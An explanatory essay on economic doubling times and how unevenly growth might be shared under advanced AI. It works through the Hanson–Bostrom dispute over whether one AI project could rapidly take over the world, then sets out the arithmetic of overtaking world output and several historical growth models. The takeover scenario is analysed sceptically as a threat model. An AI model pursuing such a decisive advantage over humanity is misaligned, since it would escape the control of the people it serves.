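# Economic doubling times and how uneven growth could be under advanced AI

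## Growth rates, doubling times and what it takes to overtake the world

An economy's doubling time is how long its output would take to double at its current growth rate. World output took centuries to double before the Industrial Revolution and has recently doubled about every 20 to 25 years, according to Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), a podcast interview with a researcher at the institute Epoch AI. AI that could do most human work might shorten the doubling time again. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much, and about whether growth would be shared fairly evenly across the world or concentrated in one country, one company or even one team.

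Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, took up the second disagreement in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He was responding to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. Hanson granted that smarter machines might greatly raise the world's growth rate, and that the growth might be uneven, but he found a "local explosion" hard to accept. In a local explosion, a single project using a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat, and within weeks that machine is strong enough to take over the world. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting minutes to years was more likely than one lasting decades. He also thought one project might emerge with a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to allow complete world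 domination. Hanson replied that better software comes from a great many separate innovations, and that no small project could produce them faster than everyone else combined.

Most of that dispute is about how innovation works, but part of it is arithmetic. The arithmetic comes first here because it shows how fast a project would have to grow and which assumptions matter.

### Three doubling times for one economy

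Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation when comparing different years. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) puts it at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) cites the IMF's higher October forecast for 2026, which is above $128 trillion. A round $120 trillion therefore fits 2025 well and is a little low for 2026, but this makes almost no difference to what follows.

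If output grows by a fraction g each year, it has doubled after T years when (1 + g) multiplied by itself T times equals 2. Taking logarithms gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in 23.4 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer at ordinary rates but is less accurate at high ones. At 30% a year, the shortcut gives 2.3 years and the exact formula gives 2.6. The 30% rate matters because Tamay Besiroglu, in the Hear This Idea interview, described "explosive growth" as roughly ten times the growth rate of frontier economies, which grow at about 3% a year. Below, explosive growth means GWP growth above 30% a year. His interviewer also had a milder case in mind, a world economy that doubles every five years or less, which requires growth of at least about 15% a year.

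Doubling times are also easier to grasp than percentages over long spans of history. The growth rates in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* range over five orders of magnitude, and few readers have a feel for the difference between 0.01% and 0.001% a year.

Estimates of the economy's present doubling time include 15, 19 and 30 years, which correspond to growth of about 4.7%, 3.7% and 2.3% a year. These estimates mostly don't conflict, because they differ in the period they cover, in whether they adjust for inflation, and in whether they describe the world or one country.

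| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World output in current dollars, 2018–2026 | 4.7% | 15 years |
| World output after inflation, average for 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| World output after inflation, 2026 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| The same, weighting countries at market exchange rates | 2.6% | 27 years |
| United States output after inflation, 2026 | 2.3% | 30 years |

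Hanson put the world economy's doubling time at 15 years, but gave neither a source nor a price basis for the figure. One way to get 15 years is to measure output in current dollars, which value each year's output at that year's prices. In the IMF's table, output in current dollars rises by 45% between 2018 and 2026, a doubling time of 15 years. Much of that rise is inflation. The table's real growth rates for the same eight years compound to only 22% at market exchange rates, a doubling time of 27 years.

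Changes in the dollar's exchange rate also distort current-dollar figures. In an older edition of the IMF's data, reproduced in DBnomics' *World*, world output falls from $79.2 trillion in 2014 to $74.9 trillion in 2015 because the dollar rose, not because the world produced 5% less.

The 19-year doubling time is based on the IMF's average growth rate of 3.7% for 2000 to 2019, as reported in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth in the Fallout from Iran War* (2026). Growth is now slower, and the IMF's latest figures are 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (13 October 2026). At those rates, the doubling times would be 20, 23 and 21 years.

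The IMF's headline growth rates also weight countries by GDP at purchasing power parity, which values a haircut or a bus ride at similar prices everywhere. This gives more weight to poorer countries, which are growing faster. In the April table, emerging and developing Asia grows by 4.9% in 2026 and the advanced economies by 1.8%. Weighting by market exchange rates instead reduces Asia's share and lowers the world's growth rate by half a percentage point.

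A doubling time of 30 years fits the United States but is misleading for the world, where growth rates vary widely. At the rates in the IMF's April table for 2026, India's output would double in 11 years and Japan's in about a century.

For the question of overtaking, the real rate is the right one, and a world doubling time of about 20 years is close enough.

### Uneven between whom, and in what

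"Uneven growth" can refer to projects, firms or countries, and evidence about one is often of little use for judging the others. A project here is one organisation, or one team within it, that develops an AI system under single control. A firm may run several projects and earn most of its money from something else, so a project can grow tenfold inside a company whose sales barely grow. A country contains thousands of firms, and some of them grow by taking customers from other domestic firms, which makes growth uneven without adding to the country's output.

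Hanson's disbelief was about projects. He didn't dispute that some countries or industries would gain more than others from smarter machines, and they already grow at very different rates. According to the Khaleej Times report, 32 countries now account for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April, and the IMF sees a widening gap between countries that benefit from AI and those that don't. AI explains only part of this six-month change. War in the Middle East has pushed several Gulf economies into deep recession, and high oil prices have hurt energy importers. The size of economies also matters. The United States and China together produce more than 42% of world output, by Voronoi's count, so a few countries would supply most of the growth even if every economy grew at the same rate.

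Uneven growth is also different from uneven income. India is growing almost three times as fast as the United States, and because India is much poorer, its faster growth narrows the income gap. AI could have the opposite effect if the richest places also grew fastest, because uneven growth would then widen the gap.

Military power is a third, separate matter. A state with a small economy and a few nuclear warheads can deter a state with a large economy and none. So a project that built a good enough weapon might conceivably gain a decisive strategic advantage while still producing a modest share of GWP, and even half of GWP might leave a project dependent on a government with an army. The calculation that follows covers only output, so it puts numbers on the economic version of Hanson's question but doesn't settle who could coerce whom.

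### How long overtaking takes

Suppose a project now produces a share s of GWP and doubles its output every d years, while the rest of the world doubles its output every D years. After t years the project produces s × 2^(t/d), measured in units of today's GWP, and the rest of the world produces (1 − s) × 2^(t/D). The project has caught up when these are equal. Dividing one by the other gives

2^(t/d − t/D) = (1 − s)/s,

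and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the time to overtake:

t = log₂((1 − s)/s) / (1/d − 1/D).

The numerator is how many doublings the project is behind everyone else combined, and the denominator is how many doublings it gains on them each year.

A project with an output of $1 billion, already a large research effort, produces one part in 120,000 of the world's $120 trillion, so it trails by about 17 doublings. If it is to catch up in four weeks, growth elsewhere hardly matters, and the project has to double its output every 1.7 days. No economy or large company has ever grown at anything like that pace.

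Even this makes the local explosion, as Hanson described it, look easier than it would be, since his machine starts out weaker than one person with ordinary tools. One person is about one eight-billionth of humanity. If we simply add people up, which is crude because a civilisation can do things that separate individuals could not, a machine equal to one person would need 33 doublings to match humanity. Doing that in four weeks means doubling about every 20 hours.

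An organisation with an output of $70 billion a year, the order of magnitude of a leading AI company's revenue, is 10.7 doublings behind the rest of the world. If its output doubles every six months while the rest of the world's doubles every 20 years, it overtakes the world in about 5.5 years. A six-month doubling time is extremely fast for an organisation of that size, but companies have grown that fast for a while, and it does not sound absurd, as 1.7 days does.

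The table shows the time to overtake the rest of the world from these two starting points and from $30 trillion, a little below Voronoi's figure of $32.6 trillion for the United States. In every case, the rest of the world's economy doubles every 20 years.

| Starting output | Doublings behind | Doubling every month | Every six months | Every year | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 16.9 | 1.4 years | 8.7 years | 18 years | 112 years |
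| $70 billion | 10.7 | 11 months | 5.5 years | 11 years | 72 years |
| $30 trillion | 1.6 | 7 weeks | 10 months | 1.7 years | 11 years |

The last row shows why it matters whether growth is uneven between countries or between individual projects. If a country the size of the United States grew 15% a year and nobody else sped up, it could outproduce the rest of the world combined within about a decade. A project with a billion dollars of output, growing at the same rate, would need more than a century.

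Mistakes about the starting size matter little. Using $128 trillion for GWP adds a tenth of a doubling. Valuing world output at purchasing power parity raises it to $222.8 trillion in the IMF's April projection for 2026, which adds a little under one doubling.

The same goes for a more tempting mistake, which is to read a company's revenue as its output. The World Bank defines GDP, as given in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, as the sum of gross value added by all resident producers, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. A producer's value added is what it sells minus what it buys from other producers and uses up. A company that sells $70 billion of AI services and pays $50 billion to others for computing and electricity has added $20 billion. The other $50 billion is value added by its suppliers and their suppliers. In this invented but plausible example, the company starts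 12.6 doublings behind, and overtaking takes 6.4 years instead of the 5.5 calculated from revenue. The mistake should be corrected, but getting the doubling time wrong changes the result far more. If the project doubles every year instead of every six months, the wait goes from 5.5 years to 11.

A few years of constant d also don't guarantee that it will stay constant. On the IMF's figures, Guyana's economy grew by a factor of about 6.5 between 2019 and 2025, during an oil boom. That is a doubling every 2.2 years, which would count as explosive growth if the whole world had done it. The IMF projects growth of 19.7% for 2027 and 1.1% for 2031. A small economy can grow very fast when it has found something the rest of the world wants to buy, but in the case of oil, the growth can stop when the wells reach full output. Whether an AI project would run into a similar limit is an empirical question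 that can't be settled with the formula.

The calculations so far assume that D, the rest of the world's doubling time, stays at 20 years while the project doubles every six months. This implies that almost nothing the project discovers reaches anyone else. If the rest of the world came to double every year, the $70 billion project would need 10.7 years to overtake it. If everyone doubled every six months, the project would never catch up. This was Hanson's point about feedback. AI that improves software may well speed up the improvement of software, but if it does so nearly as much outside the project as inside, the project gains little on the world. The outcome therefore depends heavily on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to others by sale, copying, theft or independent discovery.

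A project on course to overtake the world would be hard to spot in GWP statistics. The $70 billion project, doubling every six months, produces less than 1% of world output after two years, about 3% after three and a third after five. Ordinary-looking world growth figures are therefore weak evidence that nothing is outgrowing the world, at least until the last two or three years before a project overtakes it.

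### What a head start is worth

People who follow AI usually express the distance between developers in months: one laboratory is six months ahead of another. To turn that into a difference in size, suppose that both follow the same path, doubling every d years, and that the second starts later by a lead L. At any moment the leader has had L more years of growth, so it is larger by a factor of

2^(L/d).

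The same lead in time produces a larger gap in size when growth is faster. If two economies both double every 20 years, a six-month lead makes the leader about 2% larger. If they double every year, it makes the leader 41% larger, and if they double every month, 64 times as large.

The speed of growth and its unevenness are hard to discuss separately because the same delay produces a larger gap when growth is faster. According to Hanson, Bostrom expected the delays between AI projects to resemble the years and decades between different nations' first nuclear weapons or rockets. A five-year delay would put the first project 19% ahead of the second if the doubling time were 20 years. The first project would be 32 times as large as the second with a doubling time of one year, and more than 10^18 times as large with a doubling time of one month. Someone who expects slow growth can therefore accept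 Bostrom's delays without accepting that the first project wins.

A project can far outgrow a rival and still be much smaller than the rest of the world economy. A project 64 times the size of a $1 billion rival has an output of $64 billion, nearly 11 doublings short of everyone else's combined output. The project stays 64 times its rival's size only while both double at the same rate. If growth speeds up as a project gets larger, that ratio increases.

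The lead in months may not stay fixed either. Suppose AI made everything happen 20 times faster, including copying and independent discovery. The doubling time would fall from 20 years to one, and the time a rival needs to catch up would fall from six months to nine days. The leader would still be 2% ahead. A head start can lead to dominance only if growth speeds up more than rivals' ability to catch up does.

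## The record read as a sequence of growth modes

The world economy's doubling time has fallen by enormous factors before, though never to weeks or months. Hanson tried to measure those falls in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised through 2000. He treated economic history as a handful of growth modes, his term for long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate, separated by transitions to much faster growth. He found that if the next transition resembles the earlier ones, the world economy could end up doubling every couple of weeks. The data, fits and dates below are from his May 2000 revision unless another date is given.

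### Fifty-four estimates and two curves

Direct estimates of GWP go back only a century or two. For earlier dates, Hanson relied on the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated GWP from population. When people live close to subsistence, population grows faster if output per person is higher, and De Long assumed a linear relation between population growth and output per person. Hanson replaced De Long's figures for three dates before 10,000 BC, all from a single forty-year-old source, with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people around 2,000,000 BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points, the oldest of them little better than informed guesses. He expressed output as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

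His first curve is a sum of four exponentials, each with its own starting size and doubling time. He picked the values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so being off by a factor of two counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1950. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola.

Three of the four exponentials are easy to recognise as hunting, farming and industry. The other, with a doubling time of 58 years, is the largest term from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson had trouble interpreting it. He suspected that it was there only because a sum of exponentials switches between modes too abruptly to match the gradual change from farming to industry. A sum of only three exponentials fitted visibly much worse.

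So he replaced the sum with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) combination, a formula economists use to describe how easily one thing can take the place of another:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

Here x is the old mode's contribution, y is the new mode's, and the power a sets how suddenly the economy switches from one to the other. At a = 1 the formula is the plain sum. When a is very large, C is almost exactly the larger of x and y, so the switch is almost instant. When a is positive but close to zero, the switch is very slow. This is because the growth rate of C is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. If y is 1,000 times as large as x, the new mode has 99.9% of the weight at a = 1 but only two-thirds at a = 0.1.

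With three exponentials and two transitions, the CES model has eight adjustable numbers, the same as the four-term sum. Its average error is 1.7%, and its total squared error is only 8.5% smaller than that of the four-term sum. Hanson still preferred it because it has no mystery mode.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES model | Largest term from |
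|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unexplained | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The bottom row is probably the source of the 15-year doubling time that Hanson gave for the present economy in 2014.

In the CES fit, the power was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson read the high value as a sign that farming replaced hunting, because the two competed for the same land and labour. He read the low value as a sign that farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farms.

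With the weights above, these powers imply that the farming mode went from 10% to 90% weight in about 2,400 years, only about 1% of a hunting doubling time. The industrial mode needs about 430 years for the same change, from roughly 1806 to 2234, or nearly half of a farming doubling time.

This is also why the table has industry taking over in 2020. Hal Finney, an early reader, at first took the 2019 in a draft for a typo, according to Hanson's mailing-list post *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000). In the CES model, 2020 is the halfway point of a very slow transition, not the year factories began to outproduce farms. Hanson conceded that much of the non-farming economy has to count as "old" for the date to make sense.

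### How a faster mode stays hidden

Some part of the economy is always growing much faster than the whole, but it nearly always slows down once it is large enough for the size of the economy to limit it. On Hanson's account, a new growth mode is the rare exception, a part that keeps its pace even after it has become most of the economy. Before then, it is too small to affect total growth.

His example is science. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Other measures of scientific activity grew at somewhat different rates, with important discoveries doubling every 20 years and the number of American engineers every ten. The world economy later sped up until it was growing almost as fast as the journals. Hanson thought this coincidence suggested, "though only weakly", that the industrial mode is driven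 by specialists who create and share knowledge. But even if he is right, nobody in 1750 could have known that journals, among the many things then growing quickly, would indicate how fast the world economy would later grow. Computer hardware was in a similar position when Hanson wrote. It had been doubling every year or two for decades, while the economy took 15 years or more to double.

A faster growth mode would give less warning. A sector that doubles every month and makes up a thousandth of the economy will match the rest in about ten months. Hanson also sketched a more gradual case, in which the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks but blends in with the old one as slowly, in relative terms, as industry did. He supposed that it first became noticeable in 2041, when it would raise the growth rate by 6% of its previous value, for example from 3% to about 3.2%. The year before, it would raise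 the rate by less than 0.4% of its value. Economists couldn't distinguish either change from normal fluctuations. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040.

### From past speed-ups to the next one

To estimate the next mode's speed, Hanson counted how many times the doubling time had halved at each past transition and assumed that the next transition would be another draw from the same distribution. In the CES model, the doubling time halved 7.9 times between hunting and farming and 7.2 times between farming and industry. For a third value, he compared the hunting mode with earlier brain growth. The brains of the largest animals had doubled in size about every 34 million years, and it takes 7.3 halvings to get from that to the hunting mode's doubling time.

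Halving the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years that many times gives 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

The four-term sum gives a much wider range. Applying its four past transitions to a 15-year doubling time gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The two slow values come from the small steps into and out of the 58-year mode, which Hanson couldn't interpret. Two curves that fit the past about equally well therefore give forecasts that differ by a factor of about 160 at the extremes, so the precision of the CES forecast comes mostly from the choice of curve.

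The estimated dates for the next transition are much worse. To get them, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. In the CES model hunting added 8.9 doublings to GWP and farming 7.6, but industry had already added more than 9.2 by 2000, which would have put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Only the 16 doublings of animal brains gave a date still to come, 2072. He then tried counting only the industrial mode's own doublings, of 6.3 years each, starting in 2020, when industry becomes the larger term. That moved the dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120. The four-term sum gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Sample dates that run from 1963 to 2162, some of them past before he wrote, are very little help in predicting when a transition would come, since they are compatible with one next year and with none in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

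Hanson's main forecast has also changed over time. He first announced it in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 mailing-list post that put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of the December 2000 version of the paper gives a doubling time measured in days, but adds that the record only "weakly suggests" it. Two later blog posts, *Testing My Growth Model* and *AI risk again* (2023), describe a slower next mode than the paper does, and in the more recent one that mode may also be a long way off.

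| Forecast | Next doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
| May 2000 | perhaps as short as two weeks | within the next century |
| December 2000 | roughly two weeks or less | within the next century |
| *Testing My Growth Model* | a month or less | within a century or so |
| *AI risk again* | a few months or less | in the next few centuries |

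The predicted length of the transition also changed, from no more than five years in the first blog post to roughly a decade in 2023. These changes are small compared with the predicted increase in growth, since all five forecasts have the world economy growing at least five times as fast as it does now. But the 2023 forecast allows for a wait several times as long as the 1998 forecast does, so the two differ on whether a reader should expect the transition in their lifetime.

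### Checking the curves against later growth

Hanson himself tested both curves by refitting them to only the data up to 1900 and projecting growth over the following century. The four-term sum implied that GWP would grow by a factor of 35 by 2000, close to the actual factor of 37 in his data. The CES model implied a factor of only 22, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concluded that the method is better at estimating how fast the economy grows in a mode than when transitions happen.

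That is a success for the sum, but forecasting the 20th century from 1900 is easier than forecasting a new mode, because industrial growth was already well under way. A harder test is whether an economist in 1500 could have forecast industrial growth knowing only the two earlier speed-ups, of roughly 150 and 250 times. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of four to six years. This is close to the 6.3 years in the CES fit, so the pattern passes on paper, but the world economy has never doubled that quickly. The fitted curve is only approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, and most of the approach still lies in the future.

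Growth since 2000 is a useful check on Hanson's model. *Re: technological accleration?* (2001), a post to a futurist mailing list, took the model to mean that the doubling time would fall to about six years over the next few decades. That overstates the fall, because the CES transition is slow. With Hanson's fitted values, the formula gives a doubling time of about 14 years in 2000, 12.5 in 2020 and 12 in 2026.

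Actual growth has been even slower. GWP should have grown between 2000 and 2019 by a factor of 2.7 according to the formula, or about 2.4 according to the four-term sum. It only doubled, according to David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The CES model also gets the direction wrong, with annual growth rising from about 5% in 2000 to nearly 6% in 2026. The IMF's figures fall from an average of 3.7% before the pandemic to 3.1% this year. War explains some of the current weakness. The IMF also said that growth would have been only 2.5% if countries and companies hadn't found ways to soften the oil shock, as reported in Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). But growth had already fallen short by 2019, before the pandemic and this war.

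Growth since 2000 doesn't refute the idea of growth modes. Hanson fitted De Long's series and not the IMF's, so some of the gap could come from how the two measure output. He also noted that his largest errors came from swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so 25 years of slower growth than the model predicts isn't unusual. But it does make the 6.3-year doubling time hard to rely on, and the two-week forecast starts from that number. If one starts instead from the observed doubling time of 20 years, and counts the change from farming to industry as a 45-fold speed-up instead of a 144-fold one, the same method gives a next doubling time of between one and five months. This is close to what Hanson has said more recently.

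In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looked for evidence in the early part of the record. Many archaeologists had believed in a burst of modern human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. His model doesn't allow for a revolution of that size in the middle of the hunting era, so he predicted a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago. He then cited new finds as support. People had been making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than anyone had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan was full of objects typical of much later sites.

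The finds suggest that farming had deep and gradual roots, which counts against a sudden revolution but also against the CES fit in his own paper. That fit has farming arriving sharply, with a power of 2.4 against 0.094 for industry. The blog post has farming arriving about as smoothly as industry did, so the finds support it over the fitted curve. They are also consistent with the view that there were no separate modes and growth simply kept accelerating.

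### Two economic transitions and no mechanism

Hanson was most impressed by how regular the jumps were. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), he pointed out that growth rates had varied widely, yet each mode had grown between 150 and 300 times faster than its predecessor. Three similar ratios would be suggestive if they were independent measurements of the same kind of thing, but they aren't quite. One compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of an economy, and Hanson said that brain size isn't directly comparable with world output. Another depends on the 6.3-year figure. Only the change from hunting to farming compares two doubling times that the economy is supposed to have reached, and the hunting figure depends on a couple of prehistoric population estimates.

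*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to *AI risk again*, makes the more basic objection that no rule of inference leads from "this happened before" to "this will happen next". To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity, for example, one would work out the physics and the economic damage. Nobody would object that the bomb changes the economy in minutes while past economic transitions took far longer. But the only way to know that the trend is irrelevant to the bomb is to work out the mechanism first, and after that the trend adds nothing.

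In what is evidently his own comment under the essay, Hanson replies that critics who call his rates arbitrary "offer no other basis for estimating such rates" and appeal only to uncertainty. This is a fair reply to anyone who proposes a different speed without any basis, but it is a weaker defence of a two-week doubling time. When the only available estimate is poor, it makes sense to widen the range, and the range in his own paper already runs from about nine days to four years.

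Hanson sketched two possible mechanisms. Perhaps a faster mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or perhaps a larger economy has more chances to find one by chance. Either would explain why growth speeds up, and why it does so after the economy has grown a great deal. Neither explains why it speeds up by a factor of 150 or 250 rather than, say, five. The fitted curves include neither mechanism. Roodman points out that, taken literally, Hanson's equations imply that the growth processes behind every later revolution were already present in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, too small to notice.

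In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but he finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess if they do. He also thinks a history of separate modes would be enough to make a future growth explosion plausible, though it would support the idea somewhat less well than continuous acceleration would. That seems about right, since assuming that 3% growth is permanent is also an extrapolation, and from a much shorter stretch of history.

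Hanson's remaining defence is that his forecast would have sounded just as fantastic before the earlier transitions. A farmer would have had good reason to dismiss the idea that output would one day double within a generation, but it did. Still, the pattern can't continue for long. If the economy doubled every two weeks, nine doublings would take about four months, and another speed-up of the usual size would then cut the doubling time to an hour or two. Hanson expected growth to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next transition at most. Anyone who uses the pattern therefore has to assume that it breaks at some point, and the past transitions don't show whether that happens before or after the next mode.

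## The record read as continuous acceleration

The same record can also be read without growth modes. On this reading, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one, so growth has been speeding up for as long as people have existed, and the farming and industrial revolutions are bumps on one long curve. This is superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The curve has three adjustable numbers, including the starting size, while each of Hanson's curves has eight.

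### An equation that reaches infinity

Let y be the size of the economy, or of the population. The equation is

growth rate of y = s × y^B.

The constant s sets the overall pace, and B sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the economy's size. At B = 0 the economy grows at the same rate whatever its size, which is ordinary exponential growth. At B = 1 an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

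The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by y, so the yearly increase is s × y^(1+B). Solving this from a starting size y₀ gives

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B).

If B is positive, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(sB), when y becomes infinite. This is called hyperbolic growth.

Doubling times show why the date is finite. Suppose B = 1 and the economy takes 20 years to double. The next doubling takes 10 years, the one after that 5, then 2.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. With a smaller B the doubling times shrink more slowly, but they still add up to a finite total. The time left depends only on B and the current growth rate:

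years left = 1 / (B × growth rate).

With B = 0.5 and growth of 1% a year, that is 200 years, which matches the figure AI Impacts gives for its own extrapolation.

### The doomsday forecast

*Doomsday* (1960) is the best-known forecast of this kind. In it, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot projected that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Choosing a Friday the 13th suggests they weren't entirely serious, and their subtitle made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years.

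They did have a serious argument. If two groups of people each grow by 1% a year, so does their combined population, and nobody in one group has to affect anybody in the other. Exponential growth is therefore what one would expect from people who don't interact. Real people compete for land and copy one another's inventions, so the size of the population should affect its growth rate. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population between AD 0 and 1958 and got a B of about 1, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

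The forecast did well for decades. In 1987 *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. By Willms's account, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. It fell below the curve around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model.

The growth rates had diverged long before that. At B = 1 the curve's growth rate is one divided by the number of years left before it reaches infinity, so it was 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1979 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. Population stayed above the curve for another quarter of a century only because it was already ahead. A good fit to the level of population or output is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration is continuing. By the start of 2026 the curve was at about 200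 billion people, while the world had a little over 8 billion.

### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the equation an economic explanation. He assumed that each person has some chance of coming up with a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Technology's growth rate is then proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, following Malthus, that better technology leads to more surviving children until income per head is back at subsistence. Population therefore grows in step with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size, as in the equation with B = 1. Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, from population data up to 1960.

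This also explains why the doomsday forecast failed. Kremer's loop works only if extra output leads to more people, but in recent decades extra output has mostly made people richer instead. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to UN figures cited by Roodman.

Output can also feed back into technology without more births, since richer societies spend more on research. In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units in the next generation, from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold,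 to 36. One more generation would take it to 1,764. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled each generation.

### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman fitted the equation to GWP and changed how it handles historical accidents. A curve drawn through dates, like the doomsday curve, treats the Black Death as a temporary departure from a path to which history returns. In Roodman's model a shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its growth in every later year. Roughly,

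growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock,

where δ is usually negative and stands for the decay of whatever makes the economy productive, and the shocks arrive continuously. An epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The model produces a whole range of possible histories, and one can ask how unusual the actual one is among them.

This also makes the estimate of B more precise. When Roodman simulated histories with a known B and tried to recover it, the estimates from his method had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's type of regression.

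His preferred data set has 36 observations of world output, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The first is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by a little under half. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median simulated history reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

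That last number depends on the equation holding forever with the same constants. That is doubtful because the results change drastically with the starting point. When Roodman includes data back to a million BC, the fitted model gives humanity's ancestors only about a 2% chance of ever taking off, but when he starts in 10,000 BC, takeoff is almost certain from the beginning. He suggests that one set of constants may not describe the world both before and after the evolution of language.

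Roodman does not expect infinite output either. His equation treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly, but real inventions come in discrete steps and take time to adopt. This alone rules out infinite output, though not enormous growth. The equation also ignores natural resources and any change in how people save and invest as growth takes off. When he adds a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, explosive growth exhausts it and output falls almost to zero. He takes the equation's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and thinks it could either explode or collapse. If it does explode, he considers AI the most plausible cause.

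### How little the ancient data can show

Estimates of ancient output are mostly estimates of population. Many of those come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they had guessed some of their early figures.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI-governance researcher, investigated the sources of such numbers in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also examined archaeological datasets that he believes economists hadn't used before, and found that the best-grounded ones were at least weak evidence against steady acceleration. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend, and thinks a one-off transition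 fits the evidence at least as well.

Even the standard population series doesn't establish whether growth was accelerating before 1700. Garfinkel's regression on it gives a B between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth, and its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in a reply, but he agreed that the data are poor. His arithmetic shows how much the evidence can depend on the population estimate for AD 0. If population grew fivefold between AD 0 and 1700, the same pace would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for AD 0 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same pace gives 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is much closer to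 the roughly fortyfold growth in the usual estimates, and most of the evidence for acceleration is gone. Roodman's uncertainty range for AD 1 is plus or minus 75%, which is more than enough to cover both cases.

Roodman checked whether errors in the early data affect his results. Lowering the oldest figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less, moves the explosion to 2050, and raising them by a factor of up to 2.7 moves it to 2043. This suggests that errors in the total amount of growth since 10,000 BC have little effect on the date. The test does less to answer Garfinkel's objection, because Roodman moved all the figures in the same direction, while telling a smooth acceleration from a step depends on how the growth was spread over the period.

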